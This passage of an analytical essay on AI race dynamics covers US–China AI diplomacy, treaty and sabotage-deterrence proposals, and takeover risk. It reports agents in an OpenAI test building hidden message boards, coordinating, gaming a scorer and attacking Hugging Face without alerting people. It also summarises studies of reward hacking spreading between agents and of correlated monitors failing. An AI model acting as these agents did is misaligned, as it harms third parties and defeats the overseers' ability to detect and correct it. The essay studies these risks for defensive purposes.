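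A second complaint is that the companies have promised to give up little. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) records the objection that the signatories of the July statement were asking Washington to stop work that their own industry could stop. A commenter on StanislavKrym's forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to the next stage of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if such a public claim were false, somebody inside the company would probably expose it. The moved staff and the evaluators make it less likely that the pause was purely for publicity. METR could settle much of the question by reporting how Anthropic used its computers between November and January.

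Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects to a larger bargain. Amodei admits that the race to the top works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that Anthropic is therefore encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, and that its own practices are far from adequate. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, which Amodei concedes in a footnote. Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it has several times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and Mowshowitz accepts that this is sometimes true.

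The companies share the third worry, that whoever pauses will lose the lead to someone else. Amodei describes a halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A commenter on the forum post argues that Anthropic should not stop alone if it thinks a good outcome is 80 per cent likely when it goes fast but only 60 per cent likely when any rival does.

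The calculation is valid, but a rival can make it too. Suppose OpenAI also gives itself an 80 per cent chance and everyone else 60. Both companies then race, although they cannot both be right about which is safer. If a joint slowdown would raise the chance to 90 per cent, both would prefer it to racing, even by their own flattering estimates. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals therefore has a reason not to stop alone, but that belief does not give it a reason to reject a joint slowdown.

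### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The American government has also punished a company for setting its own limits. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon but refused to let the military use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. After the two sides failed to agree in February 2026, the government moved to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant mainly for suppliers that a foreign enemy might exploit. Within hours OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which OpenAI said respected similar principles.

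The government had relied on two laws to make the designation, so Anthropic challenged it in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September, four days before Amodei signed the White House accord, an appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

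The quarrel was about how the military could use AI, not how fast companies should develop it, and a government has legitimate reasons not to want a supplier deciding what its armed forces may do. But the quarrel still affects the prospects for restraint, because a company considering whether to withhold a dangerous model now has to consider that its own government might treat the refusal as disloyalty and that a competitor might take the contract the same day.

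The appeals court's majority also accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Armed forces have reason to fear that a supplier might change or disable a system during a war. But a developer needs the same kind of control to correct or withdraw a model that turns out to be misaligned. If armed forces insist on models that the developer cannot change or disable, they will have to detect and stop any misalignment themselves.

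## The United States, China and plans for an international agreement

Lifland thinks the United States could not slow down for long without an international agreement, and the third step of Amodei's plan asks democracies to seek one with authoritarian states. In practice, both mean an agreement with China. Nearly every company that can train a leading model is subject to the US or Chinese government, so these two governments could impose most of the restraint that a united defence needs now. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at each of their three meetings in 2026, with a fourth meeting planned for mid-December.

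### What the two presidents agreed in September

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry counts a conversation during trade negotiations in September as the first round. Xi then made a three-day state visit to Washington.

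After the summit, the White House said the two countries would set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and a channel for telling each other about serious incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

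The Chinese and American accounts agree on the dialogue and the channel but differ in emphasis. The White House said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. A Chinese spokesperson said only that China respects the American choice of words, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The official Chinese account of the talks, in Yicai's *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), keeps the ordinary term. In it, Xi says the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, which sounds like a complaint about American limits on chip sales. He also asks for human control of AI and joint action against its misuse. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, also stressed preventing misuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability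 in China-US ties* (2026).

Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The channel could be useful even between governments that agree on little else. If an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese computers, much as OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July, Beijing would have to decide quickly whether the American government had ordered the break-in, and a prompt call might prevent retaliation.

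But Berkowitz points out that nobody has said which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天 wanted the November meeting to settle this. It suggested that the two sides first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a loss of control, then decide which incidents a government must report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if it fails to report one. It also wanted more countries to take part. A Chinese official involved in the negotiations told the account that there had been too little time in September to work out such details.

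The last of those questions about reporting is the hardest. Scientists in southern Africa reported Omicron promptly, and other countries responded with travel bans. Reporting an escaped model could also hurt a government, since it would be admitting a failure to its main rival and perhaps revealing how capable its systems were. It has much more reason to report an incident when its rival can already see it.

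### The exchange due in November

On 8 October a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the China-US dialogue on AI would hold its first meeting. The spokeswoman referred the question to another department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*. A month later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which reported both remarks.

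Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next round of the dialogue as due that month. It is unclear whether officials held that round separately or let the leaders' conversation take its place. No agreed testing method or definition of an incident is publicly known.

The one new result was a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, which Bessent said the presidents had agreed to, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He once described it as covering "any military decisions" and once as covering only "major military actions". These are very different commitments, since armies already use software to intercept missiles faster than a person could approve each shot.

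Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control, but does not mention the military promise. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the promise would work. Xi had already agreed with President Biden in 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither promise lets one side inspect the other's command systems. A human who approves every AI recommendation in two seconds would also technically satisfy both.

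### How each government describes the other

Trump does not want the talks to slow American companies down. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, and Berkowitz reports that Trump thinks beating China matters most in the AI race. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). But according to the Chinese account of the September talks, he said that AI concerns the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it.

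Trump's officials argue that restraint would be dangerous because of China. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that a White House memo accused Chinese organisations of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal the most advanced American AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers can rent in overseas data centres.

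Chinese commentators describe the United States as the side that refuses to cooperate. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation and warned against an "AI Iron Curtain" (Tian, *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*). Asia Times (2026) reports that state media were less friendly before the September summit, saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared it was losing and that further restrictions would only push Chinese companies to build their own supply chain.

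Official Chinese warnings about AI itself have become stronger. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to the most advanced AI, cites speeches by Xi and the vice-premier Ding Xuexiang. In November an essay on global AI governance in *Qiushi*, the party's journal of theory, said that the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human control, and that AI able to improve itself very quickly might threaten humanity's survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, said no Chinese outlet of comparable authority had used such strong language on the subject.

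The essay is good evidence that people near the top of the party take the danger seriously, or at least let others say so in the party's name. It is weaker evidence that China would accept limits on its own companies. China is behind and would gain from any slowdown by the United States, so it would have reason to call for one even if it thought the danger was small. An offer to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres would be stronger evidence, because China would be giving something up.

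American warnings about China have the same weakness, since they help justify policies that the administration wants anyway, including light regulation at home. But both governments now say publicly that humans must keep control, and a government that believes this has less to gain from being first to build something uncontrollable. Both are at least describing the assurance game from the two payoff tables, even if the Americans often act as though they were in a prisoner's dilemma.

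### The size of the American lead

How much the United States would give up by slowing AI development depends on its lead over China, and the available estimates of that lead measure different things.

| What is compared | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Best American and best Chinese model, on a performance ranking, March 2026** | American model 2.7 per cent ahead |
| **Best Chinese open-weight model and best public closed model, December 2026** | about three months behind |
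| **One of China's largest AI data centres and the world's largest, November 2026** | Chinese site has about 7 per cent of the capacity |
| **Chinese and American AI chips, in Bessent's opinion** | China "probably many years behind" |

The 2.7 per cent figure comes from Stanford University's AI Index, cited in an article that BCCCI reposted. In the same article, the economist Michael Spence told *China Daily* that there was "almost no measurable difference" between American and Chinese models. A 2.7 per cent lead in a score cannot be converted into a lead in months, and the ranking leaves out models that companies have not released.

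The third comes from Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), which compared Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, with SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei produces far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. With 7 per cent of the capacity, Horinger would take more than fourteen months to do a job that takes Colossus 2 one month. The comparison covers only two sites, so the gap between the countries' total computing capacity could be larger or smaller.

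Chinese models can be nearly as good as American ones with much less computing power because followers learn from the leaders' products and publications. Chinese companies have also rented chips abroad. But computing power matters more when AI does the research, because more chips can then run more AI researchers. If AI research is heading that way, a modest American lead in today's models could grow unless China catches up in chips.

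### What a lead is good for

A government with a lead can slow down for a while without falling behind. Suppose the American lead is three months and China keeps developing at full speed. If the Americans stop completely, China draws level after three months. If they continue at half speed, China draws level after six months, in which the Americans make three months' progress. Either way, they gain three months for safety work, and the same is true at any other reduced speed, because the extra time always equals the original lead. A three-month lead therefore cannot provide the year or two that Amodei hoped for, and the best way to get that much time is for China to slow down as well.

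The case for racing starts from the same three-month lead. If AI research speeds up tenfold once AI systems do nearly all of it, the country that gets there first would make as much progress in those three months as it would in thirty at the present rate. If both governments expect this, the one ahead will be reluctant to give up any of its lead to be more cautious, and the one behind will be desperate to catch up.

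The argument for racing assumes that the leader can control what it builds. If it cannot, a thirty-month lead only produces a stronger misaligned system. So the disagreement is more about whether safety researchers would use a pause well, and whether the other side would also stop, than about the size of the lead.

A lead also makes the terms of an agreement harder to settle. If both countries freeze their AI as it is today, the United States stays ahead. If they agree on a ceiling that neither has reached, China can catch up. The United States would prefer the freeze and China the ceiling, even if both thought either was better than racing. Concessions on other issues could narrow the difference. For instance, the United States could relax its limits on chips for hospitals and factories in return for inspections of large data centres.

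### What other states can ask for

Most governments cannot train a leading model, but they would suffer from a takeover as much as anyone. On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked other countries to agree that humans must always stay in control of AI. His office set out the idea in *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027 and intends to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". Countries that joined would commit to human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and use of the technology for beneficial purposes.

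Such principles would not limit how capable an AI may become. Disclosure could still matter if it covered incidents inside companies, which governments currently learn about mostly when the companies choose to tell them. The G20 works by consensus, so the United States could block strong wording. Britain and the United States both declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris in 2025.

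Britain and other middle-sized countries have some leverage. The chip supply chain runs through the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, and a government there could make exports conditional on inspections. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, which gives Britain expertise that most governments lack. American restrictions on renting chips overseas show that data centres in third countries matter too, because the host government can demand to know what customers are running. Governments of large markets can also set conditions for selling AI there, because companies want access.

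Most of this leverage works only if several countries use it together. If the Netherlands alone held back chipmaking machines, it would lose sales and anger the United States, while everyone shared the benefit. Washington and Beijing can also reward countries that side with them. Before the September summit, China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, according to Asia Times. This competition for partners gives each country more bargaining power, but also a reason to settle for cheap chips or models and leave the hard demands to others, as Bavaria settled with Napoleon for more land.

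### A treaty with limits on training

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would stop work towards superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at almost everything) until it could be built safely. People could still use existing safe applications.

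The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 calculations. Developers would have to declare training runs that use between 10^22 and 10^24 calculations and accept monitoring. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 calculations, roughly 20 times the limit, to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023.

States would also have to put any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared site that inspectors could monitor. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40 per cent of that. Sixteen of them would need about 18 days to reach the lower threshold and five years to reach the upper one. Smaller clusters would be exempt because they are too slow to do much harm by themselves.

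A signatory could cheat by hiding chips. With 10,000 H100s, it could repeat GPT-4's training in about two months. A government could disguise the site as an ordinary factory, since it would use roughly 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. Buying new chips secretly would be harder, because inspectors would track chips from the few plants that make them. Intelligence agencies would look for unexplained power use, and the treaty would protect employees who reported violations. The weak point is chips sold before the treaty began, since nobody has a complete list of them.

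Better methods could also undermine the limit by letting developers train stronger models within it. The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating harder to detect. Enforcing the ban would mean monitoring what scientists work on, which many people would find alarming even if they accepted limits on chips.

If a state broke the rules or refused to join, the others could withhold chips and apply economic pressure. The draft allows them to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware as a last resort. A treaty needs a threat like this because a few months' head start might be worth more to a state that cheats than any fine. But members might hesitate to carry out the threat against a nuclear power, and it will not deter a state that expects them to hesitate.

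The two main objections to this plan are that authoritarian states might cheat and that everyone would lose or postpone the benefits of better AI. Amodei's description of a halt as "infeasible and undesirable" covers both. Scher and colleagues designed the verification for parties that do not trust each other, and they think the benefits can wait until AI is safe. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will. They also say that their proposal would have been technically sufficient in late 2025, but that further progress in AI could weaken it. AI has since progressed, and a hidden laboratory could now get a great deal of research help from open-weight models that governments can no longer recall, even by treaty.

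### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that restraint need not rely on states' promises, because no great power could let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI or lose control of an AI that endangered everyone, and each could stop the other's project by sabotage. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

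Under the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state would begin by spying on its rival's AI projects. It could then secretly corrupt a training run, openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. The paper recommends that governments build data centres away from cities and make these steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. It also recommends keeping advanced chips and model weights from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats might not deter.

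Since states make no promises under this plan, cheating means pursuing dominance where the others can't see or reach it. A state might put its chips underground, spread them over many sites, or call its project something else. To stop it, rivals' spies would have to notice the project before it succeeded, and the sabotage would have to work. Suppose a state values success at 100 and being stopped at −30. If x is the chance of being stopped, the project's expected value is 100(1 − x) − 30x, which is positive as long as x is below about 77 per cent. If the rival has an 80 per cent chance of noticing in time and an 80 per cent chance of then stopping the project, x is only 64 per cent, so the state goes ahead.

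In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that the main problem with deterrence is that chips and buildings reveal too little about how advanced an AI is. A state might miss a breakthrough in methods, or attack a harmless project because it looked threatening. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that states need not identify the exact moment when an AI becomes superintelligent. They can watch for an attempt to fully automate AI research, which would require a lot of computing power and involve many people whom spies could target.

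That line has since become harder to draw. According to Amodei, companies were already using AI to build its successors in the summer of 2026, so automation is arriving gradually. No foreign sabotage of an American training run has come to light, although a successful covert attack would look like an ordinary fault. Other governments may think the line is still some way off, or they may fear retaliation more than falling behind.

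Unlike a treaty, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could restrain rivals who will not sign anything. But it is a poor basis for a united defence, because each side has to stay ready to attack the other. If an AI were misaligned, its developer's government would have good reason to ask a rival for help, but just as much to fear that admitting the problem would invite an attack.

### A slowdown that still allows progress

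A slower, supervised advance is a middle course between a halt and a race. In 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the research group Redwood Research described a version called Plan A in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. Under this plan, governments reach a strong international agreement that largely ends the race, take perhaps ten extra years and spend heavily on safety and security. The AI Futures Project gave its own proposal the same name in 2026.

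Counting chips would not be enough to catch a cheat, because work would continue at large data centres. A signatory could use an approved site to build stronger models while describing the work as safety research. Inspectors would have to check what the computers were running, and states and companies would resist this because it could expose their secrets. If inspectors found a violation, the other members could withhold chips from the violator or resume full-speed development themselves, but resuming development would end the slowdown.

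The slower the agreed pace, the more a cheat can gain before anyone notices. Suppose the members move at a tenth of full speed and one of them secretly works at full speed for six months. It gains a lead of 0.45 years of full-speed progress (0.9 × 0.5), which would take the others four and a half years to make at the agreed pace. A ten-year plan therefore needs inspectors who can find a violation in weeks.

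Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, objects in *"Shut It Down" is simpler than "Controlled Takeoff"* (2025) that a supervised advance needs nearly everything a halt needs, including an agreement and control of chips. It also needs rules about who may continue and judges to decide when continuing is safe, and companies would press those judges to approve. Supporters of a slowdown reply that researchers need stronger AI systems to study, and that AI of roughly human ability could do much of the safety work. That is a serious advantage if the systems report their results honestly, but whether they do is one of the things the research is supposed to establish.

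Greenblatt gave rough odds for five situations and for an AI takeover in each:

| Situation | Chance that it arises | Chance of takeover if it does |
|---|---|---|
| **A: strong international agreement, perhaps ten extra years** | 5% | 7% |
| **B: American government secures one to three years for safety** | 10% | 13% |
| **C: leading company spends its own lead on safety** | 25% | 20% |
| **D: leading company does little, but some staff try** | 45% | 45% |
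| **E: almost nobody makes a serious effort** | 15% | 75% |

Multiplying each pair and adding the results gives an overall chance of takeover of about 38 per cent. These are one researcher's guesses from October 2025, before the summits and the companies' calls for a slowdown. On his numbers, moving ten points of probability from D to A would lower the overall risk by nearly four points, and moving them to C instead would lower it by two and a half. A company willing to use up its own lead would therefore provide about two-thirds of the benefit of an international agreement, without needing China's consent.

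## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident and whether AI systems would act as one side

Karnofsky's argument that AI could defeat everyone combined assumes that AI systems would coordinate against people. If they didn't, a divided humanity might face equally divided opponents. The best evidence so far on whether they would coordinate comes from July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents jointly attacked Hugging Face during a test.

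### The attack on Hugging Face

On 7 and 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. An agent proves its success by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 95 per cent of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was already on sale.

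Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. OpenAI says in its technical report that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat, and some found they could leave notes for each other in an internal service that supplied software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and some copied private data and code.

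Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, and most hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face, not just answers. OpenAI was not running any such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

### Coordinators, volunteers and mistakes

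One agent took over an earlier agent's notes and began assigning work. While it was active, it sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board, and the agents it recruited passed tasks on to others. When the attack on Hugging Face began, over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already established on the board joined in.

Some of the group's experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them. Coordinators looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Several volunteered and crashed. One agent with a very large budget hesitated before concluding, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." A general method of fooling the scorer would have been a public good for the agents, yet METR saw no sign of free-riding. By contrast, many groups of people in Milinski's climate game failed to pay for their public good.

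However, the volunteers often gave up little. Many thought the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag. Suppose an agent has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and by giving it up can raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. The others would gain three expected passes between them, so the agent should volunteer if it values another agent's success at least a sixtieth as much as its own. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments cancelled its own attempt shortly before submitting because it judged the risk to its task too high.

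The agents also got in each other's way. They overwrote shared files, raised false alarms and misidentified one another. One announced a risky step and gave others about 40 seconds to object. The agents had still not found a general way to fool the scorer by 13 July, when METR's study period ended.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part for ethical reasons. But in about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, METR found only three to six cases where an agent considered alerting people, and none did. It found little sign that agents were trying to hide from human investigators, as opposed to the scorer and automatic security checks. This finding is less certain than the others because the investigators had to use GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the records and could not rule out that it had misled them about a group that included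 its own copies.

### A shared task and a shared goal

These agents had nearly identical training and the same kind of task, which is enough to explain most of their cooperation. OpenAI had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official tool. In some training runs, agents improvised their own channels and were rewarded for it, which OpenAI thinks made the behaviour more likely. Serious forms of unauthorised communication, such as passing on data, became much more common as training continued.

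A shared long-term goal would be different. For example, the agents might all still seek power after the test was over. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 21 in helping other agents. Some did work that helped the group but could not improve their own scores. That looks like a general inclination to help other agents, but it falls well short of a plan to take over from people. METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

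Cooperation can outlast a task even without such a goal. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of an internal system. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks that within six months agents will probably be able to set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is understandable as a judgement about how well agents can now work together, but it goes beyond the evidence as a judgement about what they want. Cotra accepts that these agents were hardly trying to be secretive.

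### What people did about it

OpenAI had warnings that agents were using message boards. One of its teams noticed them using one in late May, and a security alert led staff to another in late June, but they decided the test did not need to stop. In early July the agents' traffic brought down the software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and deleted the board, but the agents created a new one by another method, as Scientific American also reports. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet realise that the board existed or why it mattered.

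Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that when the company announced the attack three days later, it still did not know which model was responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after another alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. The two companies compared their findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had searched its records when Hugging Face announced the attack, it might have found the connection four days earlier.

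OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July and soon shut down the research model. It let two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher work on its premises for six days, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. The three visitors took no fee. They admitted that some of their editing decisions reflected a worry that other companies might stop inviting outsiders in, but stood by their conclusions. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted on the day the reports came out that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

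Other organisations also reported incidents. Meta disclosed that one of its models had gained internet access through a testing error and exploited a weakness at another company. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a test. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents used accounts and material it had left for them. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of the alert and investigated it with Anthropic and OpenAI.

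A Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government ordered it. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* points out that the bill was drafted before the disclosure, and that its duty to report incidents would not cover incidents during structured testing, so OpenAI might not have had to report this one. The attack was one of Amodei's reasons for proposing a slowdown in September.

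### Experiments with groups of agents

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, has since studied how bad behaviour spreads between agents, using 17 controlled experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by cheating, and their instructions forbade cheating. In one widely tested model, 7 per cent of agents cheated when working alone. Among agents who saw in a shared record that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94 per cent cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

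Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2 per cent of the rest. Warnings from honest agents greatly reduced cheating. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A warning worked much less well once the record showed that the cheat had succeeded.

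Models differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 trials. Vaid notes that another study found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than one of OpenAI's, so the result may depend on the setting. The agents that did cheat may have copied the method because it worked, not out of loyalty to the agent that found it.

Agents in a team can also neglect safety without anyone setting a bad example. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 a patient. This was impossible, because even a perfect program would have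 cost $1,445 a patient to catch 95 per cent of cases.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, programs written by teams of agents caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than those written by a single agent. The same model's teams did only 3 points worse when the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the whole program, notice the missed cases and try to fix them, and these differences statistically explained 84 per cent of the gap. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help, but putting one agent in charge of safety and giving every agent a written safety specification did. The researchers tested only Claude models.

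Teams do badly in another way when their members work for different people. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, compared one agent serving every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent, across 77 scenarios. In one set, researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. These are the average results, as a percentage of the best possible:

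| Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk | Separate agents that cannot talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 64% | 30% | 7% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 32% | 12% | 2% |

As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. Agents running on some other companies' models repeatedly cancelled or cut back their teammates' jobs without asking. Exchanging messages did not always help. When agents booked urgent appointments at a clinic, teams of Opus 5 did better without messages, perhaps because they could already read shared notes about the patients.

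Copies of one model can therefore spread a cheat quickly and still fail to share a budget. Having overlapping aims seems to matter more than being copies. A way to fool the scorer would have helped every agent in the July incident, whereas computing time spent on one researcher's job was not available for another's. But these failures do not protect people permanently. Adding a leader improved the budget teams at every size, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face found coordinators without human help.

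### Whether AIs could trust each other

AI systems have some advantages over people in cooperating. They can exchange long documents in seconds, and a copy can often predict what another copy will do. They might also be able to prove their intentions by showing each other their code. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games of this kind in 2004. Suppose each player in the prisoner's dilemma from the first payoff table submits a program that can read the other player's program. One possible program holds back if the other is an exact copy of itself and otherwise races. If both players submit this program, they get 3 each. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 2, so neither has a reason to switch, which removes the commitment problem.

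The proof works best for exact copies, because it is easy to check that two files are identical. Nobody can yet reliably tell what a different model will do from its billions of parameters. An AI would also need evidence that the file it had inspected was the one running. Companies keep the parameters of their best models secret, so rivals' AIs would normally have nothing to inspect.

AIs built by different owners would probably also want different things. An AI that helped another take over would then be at its mercy, as Diarmait was at Strongbow's after the fall of Dublin. It might do better to report the plot to people. Even copies of the same AI can have conflicting aims if each works for a different user. The agents in July ran on the same model and did the same type of task, yet some began signing their messages because others could impersonate them.

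AIs from different companies might still cooperate. Developers train them on much the same text by similar methods, and METR notes that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards. Systems with different goals could share an interest in escaping human control, at least until they had escaped it, just as Austria, Prussia and Russia fought Napoleon together and then quarrelled over Poland. Still, the evidence for unity is much stronger for models from the same company than for models from rival companies.

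### What this means for a human defence

Karnofsky warned that spreading AIs among many companies offers little safety if they would all act together. Using one AI to watch another would also achieve much less. If three monitors each have an 80 per cent chance of reporting a plot and decide independently, all three fail to report it only 0.8 per cent of the time. If they always make the same decision, all three fail 20 per cent of the time, and adding more monitors does not help. People would need to unite before such systems became powerful, because afterwards a single opponent could bargain with each government in turn.

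Divided AIs would give people more chances to get warnings and to play one system off against another. But people would be safe only if some of the AIs were on their side, or at least needed them. Henry II went to Ireland because he distrusted Strongbow, but their rivalry did not give the Irish their country back. Competing AIs would also have reason to look for human allies, which could turn existing conflicts between states into conflicts between alliances of people and machines.

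If only one company's AIs were united, its rivals and governments could still contain them, using other developers' models as monitors and investigators. That is a good reason not to rely on a single developer's models to check each other. Humans could also unite more easily in this case, since the defenders would have more power than the AIs and would not need every state to join. But they would have to learn of the danger in time. In July the victim noticed the attack before the developer did, and the agents had left most of their messages where investigators could read them.

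## How an AI could recruit human helpers

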